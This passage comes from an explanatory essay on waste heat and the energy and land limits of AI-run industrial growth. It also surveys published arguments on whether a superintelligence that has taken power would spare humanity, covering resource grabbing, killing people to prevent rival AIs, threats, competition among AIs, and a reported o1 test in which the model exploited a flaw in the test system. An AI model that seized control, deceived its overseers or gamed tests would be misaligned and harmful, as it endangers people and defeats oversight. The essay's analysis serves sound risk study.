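The formula gives the temperature after the oceans have had time to warm. Heat of 2.4 watts per square metre would take about four years to warm the top 70 metres of the sea by 1°C, even if none of it escaped. Energy use that doubled every year would therefore rise much faster than the temperature, and a government that waited for clear signs of warming could act several doublings too late. But waste heat stops as soon as the machines do, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries.

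Economic growth does not have to increase energy use at the same rate. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) combined simple economic and physical models to test how much this affects the limits to growth. Across a plausible range of assumptions, they found that waste heat either never limited growth or did so within a few hundred years. Faster population growth could postpone the limit because it led to more innovation. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents a model in which growth lasts only if something is done about the heat.

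### Heat from different energy sources

Using coal, oil, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar power beamed down from space also adds heat, because most of the sunlight it collects would have missed the Earth. Wind turbines and dams add almost none, because they use energy that sunlight has already delivered.

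Solar panels on the ground are in between. Most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but panels are usually darker than the surface they cover. The extra heat for each unit of electricity is

(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / panel efficiency

Suppose a solar panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity, the typical efficiency given in *Macroeconomic dynamics*. The table compares this panel with other power sources, using rough efficiencies for power plants.

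| Source of 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity | Heat added to the Earth |
|---|---|
| Coal, fission, or fusion driving steam turbines | about 3 kilowatt-hours |
| Gas | about 2 |
| Power beamed from space | a little over 1 |
| Panels on bright desert that reflects 30% | 1 |
| Panels on farmland that reflects 20% | 0.5 |
| Wind and hydroelectric power | almost 0 |

Balbi and Lingam calculate a lower bound of 0.3 units of added heat per unit of energy for solar power, assuming perfectly black panels with 100% efficiency. With realistic panels, replacing nuclear plants with desert solar farms would cut the added heat by about two-thirds, which would delay a given amount of warming by only one or two doublings of energy use.

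Expanding solar power would use up the available land before it caused much warming. At the output Bolinger and Bolinger measured for sun-tracking panels, supplying all the energy people use today would take about 1.8 million square kilometres. After three doublings of energy use, the panels would cover nearly as much land as all the world's crops. After six, they would cover about 110 million square kilometres, more than four-fifths of the global land area given by Matej and colleagues. More efficient panels, or panels floating at sea, would reduce the land needed, but people would probably notice the loss of farmland and wild habitat long before they noticed the heat.

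### How fast AI-run industry could double

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how quickly industry could grow once AI can do human cognitive work. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. They roughly estimate that output could double as workers become more productive, triple as firms are run better, and double again as people whose office work AI has taken over move into manual jobs.

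Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour, it could double in about a year. They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each.

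Davidson and Hadshar think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies, which have brains and fairly complex behavior, can multiply that fast. This is the weakest part of the estimate, since flies grow from food that other organisms have already made, while a machine economy would have to start with ore and sunlight. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than usual.

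Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, bases his estimate on better data from the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates how fast the economy could expand if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. He finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half of output went to human consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

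Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Binder assumes that robots are cheap and remove this limit. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

He expects a slow start because few of the necessary robots and factories exist. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after AI becomes capable enough, then two years to double again. If total energy use followed that path and then doubled annually, six doublings would take about ten years.

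Both estimates depend on AI being able to run mines, factories and building sites without people, which no AI system has done. If AI could do this, annual doubling seems possible but far from certain. Binder's tables describe how American industry worked with human labour in 2017, so using them could understate growth in a redesigned economy or overstate it in one that had to replace every human skill at once.

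### What could slow the growth

Production of most types of robots is far from doubling every year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though humanoid production has been doubling every six months. Makers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, production would reach that limit in about two and a half years, but Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it.

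Energy also limits how fast industry can grow. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, according to a comment on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. An economy that ran only on such panels could therefore not double much faster than once a year, even if it spent all its electricity on making more of them. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take nearly two years to double at present costs, because it would have to build many more panels, batteries and nuclear plants.

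Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but he doesn't expect a general shortage of minerals. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. Davidson and Hadshar also guess that materials won't be the limit, since industries have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. That record is reassuring about the next few doublings, but it is much weaker evidence about a thousandfold expansion, which has no precedent on a similar timescale.

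Waste heat could stop industrial growth even if there were enough minerals for it. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If all that energy added heat, the formula gives 11°C of direct warming at the low end and almost 80°C at the high end. Solar farms like today's could not supply even the low end, which would take more than three times the Earth's entire surface. Growth on that scale would have to happen mostly in space, or it would make the Earth uninhabitable.

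Binder's tables cannot show this limit because they record only what industries buy from one another. No industry pays for the Earth's capacity to get rid of heat, so using it up would not raise anyone's costs until the damage had begun.

### Heat near data centres

The electricity that data centres used in 2025 is enough to warm the planet by only about 0.00003°C. Waste heat is more noticeable where people use a lot of energy in a small area. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives average waste heat of 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, about 10 and 17 times the world average. In parts of Tokyo with many office buildings, air conditioners raise summer temperatures by nearly 2°C, according to a 2007 study that Common Dreams describes.

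A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt also releases 1 gigawatt of heat. If a breeze of 3 metres per second carried that heat away in a stream of air 2 kilometres wide and 100 metres deep, the air just downwind would be about 1.4°C warmer. After the heat had spread through a stream 10 kilometres wide and 500 metres deep, the air would be about 0.06°C warmer. Neighbours could therefore feel the heat on a still summer night, but people in a town several kilometres away probably would not. Evaporative cooling warms the air less but makes it more humid.

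Satellite measurements can make a data centre's heat look greater than it is. Many satellites record the temperature of the ground, and a roof or car park gets much hotter in the sun than the field it replaced, even with no servers running. Comparing the same site before and after construction therefore measures both waste heat and the effect of changing the land. Researchers could separate the two by comparing data centres with warehouses of a similar size, or by measuring air temperature upwind and downwind. Heat from the servers would be unlikely to explain an average rise of a degree or more several kilometres away.

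### Pollution and changes to the air

If the new industry burned fossil fuels, its emissions would do much more harm than its waste heat. Greenhouse gases already heat the Earth nearly 70 times as much as the waste heat from human energy use. Binder expects climate damage to limit the burning of coal and gas before supplies run out.

A machine economy could also change the air without burning anything. Chip factories use some fluorine compounds that, if they escape, cause thousands of times as much warming as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. Mines and refineries produce acids, dust and toxic metals. Companies have some reason to control this pollution because their workers and neighbours get sick, sue and vote. An industry with no human workers would have less reason, unless the pollution also damaged its machines. As with wild species, damage to their habitat could harm people more than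 competition for food.

### Harm without competition for a resource

Unlike R* competition, waste heat can harm people without depleting any resource they need. People could have enough food, water and electricity and still die of heat.

In the equations for a single resource, a change in temperature alters the growth and loss rates. Enough heat could therefore eliminate a population even if it had plenty of every resource and no competitor. Less extreme heat could make a population lose a competition it would otherwise have won, as *Asterionella* did in warmer water.

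Protections that work against a competitor may fail against heat. Farmers who own their land can refuse to sell it for a data centre, but they cannot keep it cool if the whole planet warms. A legal reserve for people would not protect them either, because winds and ocean currents would carry heat into it. The machines' R* would not matter, and a wasteful industry that needed far more electricity than people did could do more harm than an efficient one.

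One could treat the Earth's capacity to shed heat at a tolerable temperature as a shared resource that industry uses up. People and machines would then compete for it, and machines would have an advantage because they tolerate more heat. This view is useful for thinking about regulation, but it stretches Tilman's definition of a resource, because a cooler planet would not make the human population grow.

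### Cooling, space and legal limits

AI systems need cooling too, so one might expect their owners to stop before the planet became too hot. But the machines' limits are much less strict than people's. Balbi and Lingam give the standard formula for the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine:

1 − (temperature of the surroundings)/(temperature of the heat source)

A power plant with steam at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin has a maximum possible efficiency of 62.5%. If the surroundings warmed by 10°C, this would fall only to about 61%. Data centres would spend more on cooling, but could still operate in a climate that killed many people. Self-interest would protect people better if the owners lived on Earth and cared about their own comfort.

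Moving industry into space would avoid the problem, since heat released there need not reach the Earth. A radiator at 57°C gives off about 670 watts per square metre from each side, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would need about three-quarters of a square kilometre of two-sided panels if they stayed in shadow. Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a growing industrial species: it expands into space, stops growing or destroys its habitat. But moving industry into space would help only if it happened early enough, and the industry would have to build its rockets and first space factories on Earth. Very large structures in space could also block sunlight from reaching the Earth.

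People or machines could instead offset the heat by reflecting more sunlight, with particles in the atmosphere or a shade in space. Cancelling 2.4 watts per square metre would require Earth to absorb about 1% less sunlight, which would leave slightly less light for crops and solar panels. The shade would have to double in size every time the added heat doubled.

A legal limit on heat would be simpler. Governments could calculate the heat from each power plant's output and type, and large plants are hard to hide. A limit of ten times today's energy use would keep eventual warming from waste heat to around 0.3°C, even with feedbacks, and would still allow most of what people might want. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output, and more efficient machines could supply some of that growth without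 extra energy.

Enforcing the limit would be harder than calculating it. A country that broke it would get all the extra output but suffer only part of the warming. Binder doubts that a ban on automated industry could last, because any state that allowed the robots would quickly become richer and stronger than its rivals. A limit on heat is less restrictive than a ban and allows several years of rapid growth, so governments might find it easier to accept. They would need to agree on it before the growth began, since an industry that doubles every year would go from half the limit to the full limit in one year.

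## Arguments about whether advanced AI would leave humans enough

Nobody has built an AI that can run an industry without people or surround the Sun with solar collectors. Predictions about how much such an AI would leave for people therefore rest on arguments and physical calculations, and no experiment or market record can test these predictions yet. Writers on both sides mostly accept the same physics but disagree about where AI would expand first, what it would value, and whether one AI or many would make the decisions.

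Most of these arguments start from the assumption that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, has already taken power from human governments and owners. The property rights that protect people in some economic models would then protect them only if the AI chose to honour those rights.

### Room beyond the Earth

The main reason for optimism is the size of the solar system. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 19 trillion times as much power as people use, and less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. According to *On Eating the Sun* (2025), the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

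Machines are also better suited to space than people. They need no air, soil or living things, and a solar panel in space can avoid night, clouds and winter. The cold helps too, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at a lower temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization could do 10³⁰ times as much computation if it waited for the universe to cool. An industry many thousands of times larger than today's would have to leave Earth in any case, because its waste heat would eventually harm the machines as well as people.

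On this view, people and AI would end up in separate habitats. AI would have so much sunlight and rock of its own that human farmland would hardly be worth taking, just as people seldom bother to take food from ants.

Companies have begun to plan for computing in orbit. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an NVIDIA accelerator, and Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Applying costs little compared with building the satellites, so the application is weak evidence that anyone will build them on that scale. Computing in orbit could save land, cooling water and grid electricity, but factories on Earth would still have to make the satellites, using the Earth's chips and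 metals.

Sunlight in space would be an exclusive resource for AI, like the insects in the earlier example, and could make AI a greater threat if AI kept using the Earth as well. The size of the solar system therefore protects people only if AI stops using the Earth, and being able to go elsewhere does not by itself give AI a reason to stop.

### Where expansion would begin

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between the Earth and the Sun, because it could harvest both. He argues that the AI would take the energy stored in forests and animals if it exceeded the energy needed to collect it, even though the Sun could supply much more.

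Soares estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If he is right, collectors that surrounded the Sun and turned a third of its light into useful power would need only about a thousandth of a second to gather as much energy as all life on Earth holds. Living things would therefore be of almost no use as fuel to an AI that already had such collectors. They could still be useful to an AI that was confined to Earth and in a hurry. Soares thinks an AI would have reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

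How long an AI would depend on the Earth is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how a fully automated industry could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The industry starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. It uses a tenth of its power to lift material into space and turns half of that material into collectors, which send back power to lift more. If each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit, the industry dismantles the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. If each batch takes six months instead, dismantling the planet takes roughly four years.

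Those figures leave out the time it would take to get the first machines to Mercury, a step that requires mines, chip factories and rockets on Earth. Until then, AI would use the same land and energy as people, and its pollution would stay in the air they breathe. In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. The idea of separate habitats therefore fits a late stage of expansion much better than the beginning.

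Soares also gives a reason other than resources that an AI might kill people. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's body. That would require far more efficient chips than today's.

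### The price of Earth's sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), accepts that leaving the Earth its sunlight would cost a superintelligence almost nothing. The Earth is a disc of radius R, about 6,400 kilometres, as seen from the Sun. At the Earth's distance d, about 150 million kilometres, the Sun's light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is

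πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth with the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion. That share comes to $77, yet Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. He could easily spend that much on something he wanted, but he doesn't have enough money for every possible $77 purchase. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would likewise need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, and that the small amount of energy involved is not itself a reason.

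How much sunlight the AI gave up would depend on the design of the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg place theirs at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, with enough collectors to cover a complete sphere. The AI could leave a gap that followed the Earth around its orbit. It would be simpler to leave open the whole ring that this gap passes over in a year, because then nobody would have to track the Earth. The ring takes up R/d of the sphere, where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. This is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 100,000 times as much as the gap.

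Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. A gap at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people to see the whole Sun.

| What stays open | Share of the sphere if the Sun were a point | Share needed for a full view of the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A permanent ring | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

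Most of the light that passed through the wider gap would miss the Earth, and collectors further out could catch it. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore the minimum loss from sparing the Earth's sunlight, and even a wide permanent ring would lose less than 1% of the Sun's output. The collectors could not avoid the ring entirely, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so they would have to turn edge-on as they passed through.

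Without a gap or ring, the Earth would lose its light quickly. If the swarm grew at the rate Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply, it would block about 5% of the sunlight three years before completion and more than a third one year before. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze. The Earth's temperature would depend on where the swarm sent its waste heat, but that heat would be infrared, which plants cannot use to grow.

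Yudkowsky says his comparison is meant to refute only the claim that superintelligences will leave people alone because the solar system is large, and it does this well. He also points out that an AI that did care about people would hardly need a large solar system to leave them enough. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 billion watts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

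One weakness of the comparison is that people would be asking to keep something they already had, rather than asking for a gift. Many people who ignore beggars would never rob one. A reply to Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings without being especially fond of humans. Such an AI would not create people, but it would avoid harming existing ones. But a completely indifferent AI would see no difference between refusing a gift and taking something away.

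Yudkowsky also argues that an AI would want all the sunlight, rather than stopping at a few billion watts, because AI companies keep whatever solves hard problems and replace whatever gives up. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He cites a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the computer and retrieved the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy for goals of its own.

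### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so he thinks the argument depends on whether AI would care about people even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods that few still believe in. An AI's preferences might be just as messy, and it would have dealt with people throughout its early history. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

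In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt suggests that keeping people alive would hold AI back mainly early on, when it would have to slow its industrial growth on Earth to avoid killing them. He guesses the delay would be less than a month, and very probably less than a year, which would reduce what AI could eventually obtain by well under a billionth.

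Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, the furthest of them about 13 billion light-years away. Because the universe is expanding, that limit moves closer by nearly a light-year for every year of delay. Waiting a year would therefore put about one galaxy out of reach, or a quarter of a billionth of the total, and waiting a month would put less than a tenth of a galaxy out of reach.

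Whether leaving humans one galaxy would be a small sacrifice for an AI depends on its preferences. One galaxy in 4 billion is a tiny share, but it contains around a hundred billion stars. If an AI gave a small, fixed value to human survival and some value to every star, the stars would easily outweigh human survival. It would spare people only if it would give up a small share of its resources for them however much it had, or if it refused on principle to kill for gain. Many people have such preferences, and would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to acquire another galaxy.

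Keeping people alive is also a lower standard than leaving them enough to live as they do now. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only slight concern for people might let the oceans boil and keep people in shelters, because preserving the Earth would take more resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. He counts this as death for anyone who would object to it.

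The table gives his rough guesses about what would happen if AI had taken over.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial growth has not already killed everyone. Overall, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction and, averaging across outcomes, expects about half of all people to die. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also stresses that people would lose control of their future even if they survived.

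Greenblatt's most important guess is an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. A reader who replied to the notes put the chance at no more than 10% to 15%. If we use 15% and leave the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning unchanged, the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people rises from about 25% to almost 90%. Neither Greenblatt nor the reader has data that could settle the disagreement.

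Soares and Yudkowsky make their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The book explains why AIs might not care about people by comparing training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but it gave people a taste for sweetness, which they can now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, training might give an AI a preference for something connected with people that it could satisfy better without them.

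The book's online supplement, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, warns against assuming that an AI that acts kindly 95% of the time is 95% kind. In his answer to Christiano, Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation of humans, which he doesn't count as human survival. He thinks giving an AI even slight concern of the right kind is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

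People's treatment of wild species offers some support to each side. People have protected tigers and turtles, but they have also bred wolves into dogs to suit themselves. Both cases reflect human preferences, and an AI's preferences would come from a very different process.

### Trade and threats

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if they had something to sell. Yudkowsky replies that people would have to turn the Earth's sunlight into something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, which would be a strange coincidence. Soares adds that an AI with advanced enough technology could rearrange the atoms in a human body into a better trading partner. This makes trade a poor long-term protection, but trade could help during a takeover. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might spare people to keep human allies while it still needed them.

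Other powerful beings could also pay an AI to spare people. For example, the AI might meet aliens who cared about humans, and sell them living people or stored copies of human brains. Soares accepts that this is plausible, but doesn't think it is what people have in mind when they hope to survive.

David Matolcsi (2024) defends a related idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If people succeed in controlling AI, they could later create many simulated worlds, each containing an AI that believes it has just taken over, and reward the simulated AIs that spare humanity. An AI that really had taken over could not be sure that it was outside a simulation, so it might spare people in the hope of a reward.

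This argument works only if the AI understands it, takes it seriously and finds no way to tell which world it is in. If the main disadvantage of sparing people comes early, the AI must also accept the argument before it has had long to think or can run large simulations to judge whether anyone is likely to reward it. Soares has argued separately that decision theory will not save humanity in this way.

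An AI that had no use for people's land or energy might still threaten and harm them because somebody valued them. Christiano thinks a relatively weak AI might threaten people to make them surrender, and carry out some of the threats. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could also threaten to harm humans to extract something from others who cared about them. He considers this unlikely but thinks the result could be worse than death.

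### One planner or many competitors

A delay that would matter little to a single AI could put an AI with rivals at a disadvantage. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every year. If one delays its growth by a month to keep the Earth habitable, its industry ends up about 6% smaller than the other's. If the industries double every month, it ends up half the size. If restraint slows growth permanently, the gap keeps widening. An industry that doubled every 13 months instead of every 12 would be about 41% smaller than its rival after ten years.

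Christiano considers conflict among powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster would hardly increase the total AIs could obtain, but it could give one AI a much larger share. Greenblatt likewise lists an industrial race among AIs that fail to coordinate as a case in which the AIs' slight concern for people would not save them. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly become too strong to challenge. If so, no race would force that AI to harm people, and their survival would depend almost entirely on its values.

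Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would also change which AIs existed. Natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and multiplies at different rates. Companies and armies would copy the AI systems that helped them win, and Hendrycks expects these to be more selfish and more willing to deceive than the systems they replaced. Restraint towards people would then tend to disappear even if no AI decided to abandon it. An important objection is that software can copy itself exactly and check the copies, so one AI's lineage would have little variation for selection to act on. Selection between different companies' or countries' AIs could still be strong.

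R* theory applies only to this disagreement about competition, because the populations it describes never limit their own consumption. A single AI in control of all the energy could stop at whatever level it chose, so we could not predict from its R* how much it would leave. It might take everything or leave the Earth alone, however much or little energy it needed.

With many competing AIs, restraint works like a higher R*. Suppose people need 5 units of a resource. One AI could keep growing until only 2 units are left, but it stops at 10 for people's sake. A second, equally capable AI without that concern can keep growing on what the first one leaves. Once it has brought the level down to 2, people die out, and the first AI has given up its share without saving them. The outcome is the same if a hundred AIs hold back and one does not, although it may take longer.

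The restrained AIs could prevent this by force or by agreement, neither of which the equations include. If they were stronger, they could guard the Earth as a territory holder keeps out a rival with a lower R*. AIs might agree to divide the solar system instead of fighting. People would have no guarantee of a share, and one commenter on Soares's post points out that European powers fought one another constantly while they colonised other peoples. But an agreement could protect the Earth while requiring each AI to give up very little, provided that at least one with enough bargaining power asked for this protection and the others kept their word.
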